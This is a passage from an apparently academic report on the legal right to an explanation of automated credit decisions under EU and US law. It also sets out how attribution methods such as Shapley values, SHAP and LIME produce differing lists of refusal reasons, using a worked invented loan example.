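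An auditor checks whether the system does what the lender claims, and so needs to reproduce old decisions. A regulator needs to compare groups and lenders. The same records can supply all five recipients, but the lender has to select and present different parts for each.

| Recipient | What they need it for | Content that serves this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Correcting mistakes, deciding whether to contest the refusal, planning another application | Their own data and where each item came from; the effect of each factor; the score and the pass mark; what would change the result; whom to contact |
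| Deployer's staff | Deciding when to overrule the score, and answering the applicant's questions | What the score predicts; how often it is wrong; which kinds of applicant were missing from the old loans; the factors in this case |
| Auditor | Checking that the system works as the lender claims | The formula and its earlier versions; training and test data; test results; a sample of past decisions to reproduce |
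| Regulator | Finding patterns that no single applicant can see, and enforcing the rules | Approval and error rates by group and over time; complaints; the lender's evidence for using each factor |
| Court | Deciding who is responsible in a particular dispute | The inputs and version behind the decision; the lender's checks; the result with the disputed fact changed; group statistics in a discrimination case; all in a form the judge and both parties can follow |

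## What European law requires an explanation to contain

Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that computers make alone. The AI Act covers decisions that rest on certain AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice. A third law, the Product Liability Directive, offers almost nothing to someone who has been refused a loan. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court answered most of that question in 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

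### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still decide this way if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The invented lender would probably rely on the contract. Article 22 would then require it to let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention an explanation.

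Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to tell people so and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit agency, and Article 15 when the person asks. An applicant who asks can also get a copy of their data and any available information about where it came from. Article 12 requires all of this to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

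The GDPR names a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which lists the safeguards people should have against automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

### Whether this amounted to a right

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016, before the GDPR applied, that it would create a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues replied the next year that it wouldn't. The European Parliament had wanted such a right in the binding text, but the final law mentioned it only in a recital, which suggested that lawmakers had deliberately left it out of the binding text. Organisations give the information under Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so it can only describe how a system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences"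 also refers to the future. On this reading, the lender would have to give the applicant an outline of its scoring method, but not the reasons for the 41.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed with Wachter and colleagues in a 2017 article, *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who gets it, and that the test should be whether it helps them use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also thought Wachter and colleagues had distinguished too sharply between explaining the system and explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same result for the same inputs, anyone with a full account of it and their own data can work out why it refused them.

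Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more concerned with whether a right to an explanation would help people than with whether it existed. The subtitle of their 2017 article calls it "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They argued that the right covered only fully automated decisions, and that the explanations engineers could produce didn't match what lawyers imagined. Most people also lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, a problem they called the "transparency fallacy". They put more hope in duties that apply before harm occurs, such as impact assessments and certification.

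The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in 2019 that a person's other rights often determine what they need to see. For example, they need to see an error to correct it, and they need to know which factors counted to show discrimination. With Gianclaudio Malgieri, she later proposed using the GDPR's impact assessments to produce explanations in layers, for the whole system, for groups of people and for the individual. For the loan, the group layer might report refusal rates for tenants and homeowners, and the individual layer would show the calculation for that applicant. This answers some of Edwards and Veale's objections because the lender does much of the work before anyone complains. But the GDPR doesn't oblige organisations to publish their assessments, so whether people see the group layer depends largely on the organisation's goodwill or a regulator.

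### Who explains a score that someone else calculated

The dispute made little practical difference to many borrowers, because lenders often buy scores from credit bureaus. The bank would say the bureau had calculated the score, and the bureau would say the bank had made the decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this to ping-pong.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bureau whose score is used this way must therefore explain its logic. If the invented lender had bought the score of 41 from a bureau and applied its pass mark mechanically, the applicant could ask the bureau how it had calculated the score.

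### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The CJEU settled what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused to give or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman known in the case as CK, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found by automated means that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed, claiming trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This didn't let her understand how it had reached the score.

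If the lender told the applicant that it gave income, time at the address and late payments equal weight, the applicant wouldn't know which of the three had counted against them, or by how much. The statement would also be false, because in this formula one late payment cancels more than seven years at an address.

CK won, but the company sent her no further information. The Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the decision, refused because they thought the company had already done enough. She sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna then noticed that the information the company had given CK showed her credit standing as very good, even though the assessment behind the original refusal had rated her unfit to pay 10 euros a month.

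The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose at a minimum. The expert listed four items: the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex; the mathematical formula; the value the company had assigned to her for each factor; and the exact intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

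Most of this is simple for the loan. The data are an income of 2,000 euros, 3 years and 1 late payment. The formula fits on one line, and the values are 20, 6 and minus 15. An interval would matter if the lender rounded incomes to the nearest hundred, because everyone earning between 1,950 and 2,049 euros would get the same 20 points. Only the list of other borrowers' scores is a problem, because it might reveal who they were.

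### What the Court decided

The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won, that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision works and of the result it reached in their case. The judges used recital 71 to interpret the article, although Wachter and colleagues had thought the recital's lack of binding force would defeat the right. Their main reason, which Selbst and Powles had also given, was that people can't properly contest a decision or give their view of it if they don't understand the reasons for it.

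The judges also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch text calls for useful information and the Romanian for relevant information, while the Spanish and Polish texts stress the information's importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an organisation can't choose to meet only the easiest one.

The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to get the result. A general description of its method isn't enough if it did something else in this case. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and, according to the German text of the judgment (the authentic version), how it used them. The duty applies however complex the method is, so a lender can't escape it by switching to a neural network, as it arguably could under the OECD's words "where feasible".

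The Court also held that an organisation can't comply by just handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list, by contrast, had the formula near the top. The loan formula isn't complex, and the lender could include it in a letter that explained in words what it did. Sending the formula alone would be risky, because some applicants wouldn't understand it.

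For credit scoring, the Court also suggested that a national court might find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that 13 years at the address would have been enough. This is a suggestion to the Vienna court and doesn't oblige every lender to explain decisions this way. It also doesn't seem to replace the duty to show which data counted, because a letter that gave only the 13 years would leave out the late payment.

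On the contradiction in CK's case, the judges ruled separately that she was entitled to see the credit profile the phone company had actually used. If it differed from what Dun & Bradstreet had told her, the company had to explain the difference.

### Weights and proof

The judgment doesn't make clear whether an explanation must include weights. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the case, had said that it should cover the method, the criteria and their weighting. The judges followed much of his opinion, but their ruling doesn't mention weighting as a requirement. Without weights, an applicant might learn that late payments lower their score, but not that one late payment lowered it by 15 points.

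The other question is whether the person must be able to check the explanation. The Vienna court worried that a company could otherwise send false information undetected. The Advocate General agreed that the person should be able to verify a consistent causal link between the method and the result. He didn't think companies had to send people algorithms they couldn't understand, but suggested anonymised examples of similar cases to help them. The Court required the explanation to describe what actually happened, but didn't say that the person must be able to prove it from the letter alone. It noted that people can check the accuracy of their own data under a different part of Article 15. An applicant can therefore find out whether the file wrongly records a late payment, but may have to rely on someone else to confirm that the lender deducted 15 points for it.

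### Trade secrets

An official or a judge is often best placed to check an explanation. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights in a lender's model could well qualify. The GDPR gives such secrets some protection, but under recital 63 they shouldn't lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

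Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because a country can't decide the outcome of every such conflict in advance. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

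Larsson and Heintz treated transparency as a matter of balancing interests but gave no rule for balancing them. The CJEU has supplied a procedure and taken the decision away from the company that wants to keep the secret, but it has not said how much weight secrecy should get. Two authorities could therefore reach different decisions on the same scoring formula.

Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because organisations don't have to disclose the algorithm to people. He is probably right about neural networks, but his reasoning is less convincing for the loan, where an honest account of the 41 reveals much of the formula. The lender would have to give its calculation to an authority and argue that competitors could profit from it, which would be a hard argument to win against an applicant who has lost a flat.

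### How German and Austrian courts have applied it

According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014, under the old data protection law, that the credit bureau SCHUFA's formula, weights and comparison groups were all trade secrets. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a regional court in Bayreuth took almost the opposite view and required an explanation of which inputs affected the score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

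The Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. The claimants had all received letters in 2023. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the letters as containing the stored data and tables with scores, rating levels, the probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score from the data.

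SCHUFA won its appeals, and the cases went back to the court in Dresden that had ruled against it. But according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the written reasons favour borrowers on what an explanation must contain. Where a score settled the outcome of an application, SCHUFA must tell the person how it rated each type of data and how much each rating counted. It can't withhold this by citing business secrecy in general terms. This largely answers the question about weights for Germany, though the ratings concern types of data, such as past payment defaults or length of credit history, and not necessarily each entry.

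Borrowers turned down by a bank usually can't show how it made the decision. Hubrig explains that if a bank refuses a borrower soon after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will now presume that the score caused the refusal. She calls this the "lightning and thunder rule".

She objects that people who simply want to know how SCHUFA assesses them have no right to the deeper explanation until a score has done them some tangible harm. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applies the same condition. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and a bad score could have led it to refuse him payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this possibility was enough. The credit agency appealed, complaining that it had to explain a decision that it might have encouraged "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned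 the lower court's decision because nobody had established that there had been a concrete decision about the man.

Both courts have some support in the wording, since Article 15 refers to automated decisions under Article 22. But it requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", so it could also cover other cases, and Hubrig is right that people lose something under the courts' reading. Vredenburgh argued for a right to explanation partly because people need to plan around the rules. Someone who hopes to borrow next year would benefit from knowing the weights now. The refused applicant in the example doesn't have this problem, because the refusal has already happened.

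The German rules changed again on 20 November 2026, when a new section 37a on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act took effect. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations, describes the section as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, with more specific transparency requirements. SCHUFA has also been replacing the model behind the four cases with one that uses twelve criteria, but the court's account of what the GDPR requires should still apply after both models are retired.

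### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the current text. Each part of the sentence that creates this right limits who can use it.

The person asking for an explanation must be affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" make the second condition partly subjective, so the person needn't prove a violation first. A borrower who suspects discrimination clearly has a fundamental right in mind, and is in a stronger position than one who only thinks the lender was too strict.

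The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems used in recruitment, education, public benefits and policing. Article 86 excludes listed systems used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. A lender might still argue that a one-line formula isn't an AI system.

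The duty falls on the deployer, which here is the lender, even if a software company built the system. The lender must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere, and exceptions under other EU or national law can remove it.

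Because of that last condition, Article 86 mostly covers cases that the GDPR doesn't. If the formula alone refuses the loan, the GDPR already entitles the applicant to an explanation. Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 41, interviews the applicant, worries about their short employment contract and refuses. If the officer drew strongly on the score, the GDPR probably still applies. If the score was one consideration among several, the GDPR may not apply, and the applicant would need Article 86. Even then the lender could dispute the claim, because recital 171 of the Act describes decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, though the article itself doesn't use that word.

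The two laws also require different explanations. Under the GDPR, the lender must tell the applicant how the computer processed their data. Under Article 86, it must explain the main elements of the whole decision, which would include the officer's worry about the contract and whether the officer could have approved the loan despite the score. The GDPR gives applicants a right to have a human reconsider a fully automated decision, but Article 86 gives no such right.

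BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the CJEU's account of a meaningful explanation should also apply to Article 86. This seems sensible, since both rights exist to help people act on a decision. BEUC also wants official guidelines that encourage lenders to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain. Explaining without being asked would probably help the most people, because someone who doesn't know that an AI system was involved is unlikely to ask.

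The article doesn't easily support BEUC's view that an explanation should let consumers spot breaches of the Act, such as biased training data or a lack of human oversight. The main elements of one loan refusal won't reveal that the lender's old loan records were skewed. BEUC wants consumers to get an explanation first and then complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. This would work better if the authority detected the breaches itself.

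### When Article 86 applies

The date when the right to an explanation takes effect has been harder to establish since July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, summarises the amendment as moving the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. A reader could easily conclude from this summary that the right to an explanation has moved too.

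On the AI Act's plain wording, however, people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. The more detailed dates in FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* show that the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers only sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the consolidated version of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to it.

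Article 86 probably applies before December 2027, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III and lawmakers didn't postpone it when they postponed other provisions. But a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then, because Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in section 1 of Chapter III and so doesn't apply yet. On this view, no high-risk systems exist in law until December 2027. A court might accept this argument.

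Under Article 111 of the Act as passed in 2024, the rules apply to high-risk systems in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that has used the same formula for years may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86.

Even if the right to an explanation already applies, two duties in Chapter III that support it are postponed until December 2027. One requires lenders to tell people when they use a high-risk system, and the other requires providers to give lenders the information they need to interpret its output. Until then, the AI Act may give an applicant a right to an explanation without requiring anyone to tell them that a system was used. An applicant who wants an explanation now should rely first on the GDPR and also cite Article 86.

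### Credit rules and proposed changes to the GDPR

A third law, the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers ordinary consumer loans. National rules under it apply from 20 November 2026, according to a briefing from the Austrian parliament (Parlament Österreich). If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a person to review the assessment and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of it, including its logic and its effect on the decision. The borrower doesn't have to prove that the computer decided alone. But the directive excludes mortgages and loans for buying property, so applicants for those would have to rely on the GDPR.

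In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, but it would not change the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15.

The proposal would also let organisations refuse or charge for an access request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could have a free copy of their medical records without giving a reason, even to prepare a claim against a dentist. Under the proposed wording, a lender might object that an applicant who asks about a refusal is preparing to sue over the flat. People often want explanations for this kind of purpose, so a broad reading of "abuse" would weaken the right more than any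 claim of trade secrecy would.

### A checklist for the loan refusal

A lender could test its reply with the following questions, which assume that the formula made the decision alone, except where stated in the table. None of these laws clearly requires the lender to justify counting years at an address, though an applicant who contests the decision can ask for a justification.

| Question | Where it comes from | Answer for this applicant |
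|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant have a right to an explanation? | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes. The system refused the loan automatically, and losing it is a significant effect |
| Which personal data did the lender use, and where did they come from? | GDPR, Article 15 | Income of 2,000 euros and 3 years at the address, from the application form; 1 late payment, from a named credit agency |
| How did the data lead to the result? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; German case law on weights | A starting value of 30, plus 20, plus 6, minus 15, makes 41; the pass mark is 60 |
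| Does this describe what actually happened? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Only if the lender used the data and the version of the formula from the day of the decision |
| Would different data have changed the result? | Suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Without the late payment, the score would be 56 and still too low; with 5 years at the address as well, it would be 60 |
| Can the applicant follow it? | GDPR, Article 12 | Plain words and a short sum; the formula alone might not do |
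| Is anything missing because it's secret? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | If so, the lender must give it to the authority or court and still explain the rest |
| How can the applicant contest the decision? | GDPR, Article 22 | The name of someone who can correct the file and change the decision |
| What did the AI system do, and what did people do? | AI Act, Article 86, if a loan officer decided | How much the score counted, and the officer's other main reasons |

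## Listing the main reasons for a decision

European courts are still deciding whether an explanation has to include weights. American lenders already have to name the factors that counted most in a refusal. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain each refusal. This kind of explanation, called a main-reasons explanation, names only a few factors. There is more than one correct way to choose these factors, even for a formula as short as the loan's.

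### The American rule on refusing credit

Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, requires a lender's statement of reasons to be "specific" and to give "the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender in the example were American, it couldn't just write that the applicant scored 41 and needed 60.

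CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example, and the hour of the application would be another if the lender scored it.

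The American rule doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A complete notice for the loan could read "income, length of residence, late payments", which is far less than the Vienna court's expert wanted for CK.

The commentary gives more precise rules for decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls between a clear pass and a clear fail and the officer then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

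A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. These factors don't replace the lender's own reasons, so an applicant who is refused can receive two lists, one for the credit score and one for the decision, and they need not match.

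### Complex models and the new state laws

The CFPB issued two circulars with specific guidance on machine learning but, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, withdrew both on 12 May 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) told lenders not to tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't accurately describe their decision.

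A lender that uses a neural network must still give reasons for its decisions. The withdrawn circulars interpreted a duty that already existed, and the commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored. The bureau issued a new rule on Regulation B in April 2026, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), published that November, still treats the duty to give principal reasons as current law. The withdrawal does change the prospect of enforcement. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as deciding not to enforce or rely on the withdrawn guidance, though the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

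Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further than federal law by requiring companies to give the principal reasons for adverse decisions in hiring, housing and other fields as well as lending, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives companies 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. On request, the company must identify the system, its version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. People can also have wrong data corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision.

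The list no longer includes principal reasons. The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output, but the affected person has no clear right to see them. Borrowers lose little because federal law still entitles them to reasons, but no such federal rule covers rejected job applicants. The state's attorney general must adopt more detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

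Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with California's rules from 1 January 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025). Their notices must give the system's purpose and the categories of personal data, and explain the system's logic in general terms (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). People can also ask how a business used the technology in a decision about them. The privacy act behind these rules exempts much of the data in a bank's loan file, so the rules will probably matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

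### Two correct lists for one refusal

The federal commentary describes two ways for lenders that use a scoring system to select reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of a reference group, which is either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The main reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

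Suppose all the lender's applicants average 2,500 euros in income, 5 years at their address and 0.2 late payments, which gives an average score of 62. Those who only just passed average 3,100 euros, 6 years and 0.8 late payments, which gives an average score of 61.

| | Applicant's points | Average points, all applicants | Difference | Average points, just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
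| Income | 20 | 25 | −5 | 31 | −11 |
| Years at the address | 6 | 10 | −4 | 12 | −6 |
| Late payments | −15 | −3 | −12 | −12 | −3 |
| Score, including the starting 30 | 41 | 62 | −21 | 61 | −20 |

The late payment is the applicant's main problem in the comparison with all applicants, but it comes last in the comparison with those who only just passed, where the main problem is income. The model, the applicant's data and the score are the same in both columns. Few applicants have a late payment, so this applicant's stands out in the first comparison. Late payments are common among people who only just passed, and those people tended to make up for them with a higher income.

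With three factors, the lender could name them all and the order wouldn't matter much. Real models often have more factors than a notice can hold, so suppose there is room for only two. The first method then lists late payments and income, while the second lists income and length of residence. If the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can't tell from the second notice that anything in their credit file counted against them. The rule that a lender can't leave out a principal reason doesn't prevent this, because the method determines which reasons are principal.

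Shanklin and colleagues prefer to compare refused applicants with a reference close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they think the comparison should be with the standard for approval. Notices are also supposed to educate applicants, and a comparison with someone who narrowly qualified shows more clearly what was missing than a comparison with someone who qualified easily.

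This is convincing for an applicant who wants to qualify next year, but less so for one whose file contains a mistake. The notices are also meant to help correct errors, as Shanklin and colleagues recognise, and a false entry can escape attention if many people near the pass mark have a genuine entry of the same kind. A lender that wants fewer disputes about credit files would have an obvious reason to choose the second method. It should therefore choose its reference group before it sees the results, and keep to it.

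### Dividing a score among its factors

The commentary's methods require each factor to have its own points, as in a traditional scorecard, but a neural network has no separate points for income that a lender could look up. The usual solution is a method from game theory, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Here it divides the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.

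The calculation starts with the reference group's values and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The change may depend on which factors have already switched, so the calculation repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

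In this formula, n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't include factor i. The size of S is |S|, and v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when factor i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

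For the late payment, with all applicants as the reference, the starting score is 62. There are four cases:

- If the late payment switches first, the score falls from 62 to 50.
- If income has already switched, it falls from 57 to 45.
- If years at the address have already switched, it falls from 58 to 46.
- If both have already switched, it falls from 53 to 41.

The four cases have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, but the change is −12 every time, so the Shapley value is −12.

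This happens with any formula that only multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Switching factor i replaces weight × group average with weight × applicant's value, and the other factors cancel out. For such a formula:

φᵢ = weight × (applicant's value − group average)

For income, this gives 1 × (20 − 25) = −5, and for the address, 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. When the score is a simple sum, the Shapley value therefore gives exactly the same results as the commentary's method, and it extends that method to models whose score is not a simple sum.

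Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the gap. Two factors that always have the same effect must get equal shares, and a factor that never changes the score must get nothing. If someone adds two models together, each factor's share in the combined model must equal the sum of its shares in the two. None of these conditions determines the reference group, so a lender can satisfy all four with either column of the table.

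### SHAP and LIME

A model with three factors has 8 possible sets of switched factors, but one with 20 has more than a million. The car-loan models with over a thousand variables have far too many sets for exact calculation this way. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of practical methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two of the main versions of SHAP. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the possible sets of features and fits a weighted regression to the results. It works with any model, but a different sample can give slightly different answers. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly, which suits the tree-based models that do well on loan records.

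SHAP users must still choose how to simulate leaving a factor out. One option is to fill in values from the whole reference group, regardless of the applicant's other data. This can create implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years at one address. The other option is to fill in only values from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining factors. But a factor the model ignores can then receive a share because it correlates with one the model uses. A lender that named such a factor as a reason would break the American rule that reasons must relate only to factors the lender scored. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options give the same result only if the factors are independent, which income, age and debts rarely are.

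LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, instead creates many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies most like the applicant more heavily, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

In its simplest form, LIME would give every applicant to the invented lender the same result, the formula's own weights: 1 for income, 2 for years and −15 for late payments. Late payments would come first even for someone who had never paid late. If the lender entered income in single euros instead of hundreds, the weight for income would shrink to 0.01. Practical versions of LIME rescale or group the values, which changes these numbers, but LIME still describes how the score responds to changes near the applicant, while SHAP divides up the gap between the applicant's score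 and other people's.

### Factors that act together

The order of switching matters when the effect of one factor depends on another. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way for banks to handle this in refusal notices. The researchers worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It first groups related data, such as several measures of credit history, into factors a person would recognise. It then picks an approved reference profile, calculates a Shapley value for each factor and reports the largest.

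Shanklin and colleagues show how this procedure can hide something the applicant could fix. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit cards raise the risk score by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 units on their own, and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so the short history and heavy card use get 2 units each. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names the missed payments and the enquiries, and leaves out the larger joint effect.

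Yet correcting the card data alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for card use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking each factor by what happens when only that factor changes has a different problem. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would give neither problem any weight. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, but they think a lender that uses the Shapley ranking has to justify dividing joint effects in this way, given the purpose of the notice.

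How a lender groups its data can also change the list of reasons. Suppose ten measures of credit history each lower an applicant's score by 3 points, and a low income lowers it by 8. Income is the top reason if the lender ranks the measures separately, but credit history is the top reason if it ranks them together, because they lower the score by 30 points in total. Grouping makes sense for items that describe the same thing, such as a card's balance, limit and percentage used. But if the notice lists only the group, the applicant may not know which item to look at.

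If two entries record the same missed payment, the lender learns nothing new from the second, but the model may take points off for both. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) therefore separates what a factor adds to the lender's knowledge of the risk from what it contributes to the gap in scores. American notices concern the gap in scores, so card debt can be listed as the main reason without being the best evidence about whether the applicant would repay.

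### How often the lists disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) were among the first to measure how often different methods give different explanations of the same decision, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between explanations. One recalled that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

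The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables, one listing 7 factors for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and the other listing 20 factors for each of 1,000 loan applicants in Germany. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, possibly because 20 factors can be ranked in many more ways than 7. They also disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression. For the network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders.

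In one study, about two dozen researchers and industry practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. This is worrying if people like them write refusal notices, because the reasons a lender gives could depend on which software its engineer prefers.

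Several of the six methods measure different things, as LIME and SHAP do for the loan formula, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend counting a difference as a real disagreement only after checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the data into the same factors, use the same reference and treat missing factors alike, and that sampling error affects neither result. They list these choices among ten items that anyone reporting factor weights should disclose.

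Sudjianto and Burakov came closer to isolating the effect of the reference group. They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records, trained a model on part of each set and chose a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. For 400 refused applicants in each set, they calculated Shapley values twice, once against 50 people chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed and once against the 50 from that group who were most similar to the applicant according to the model.

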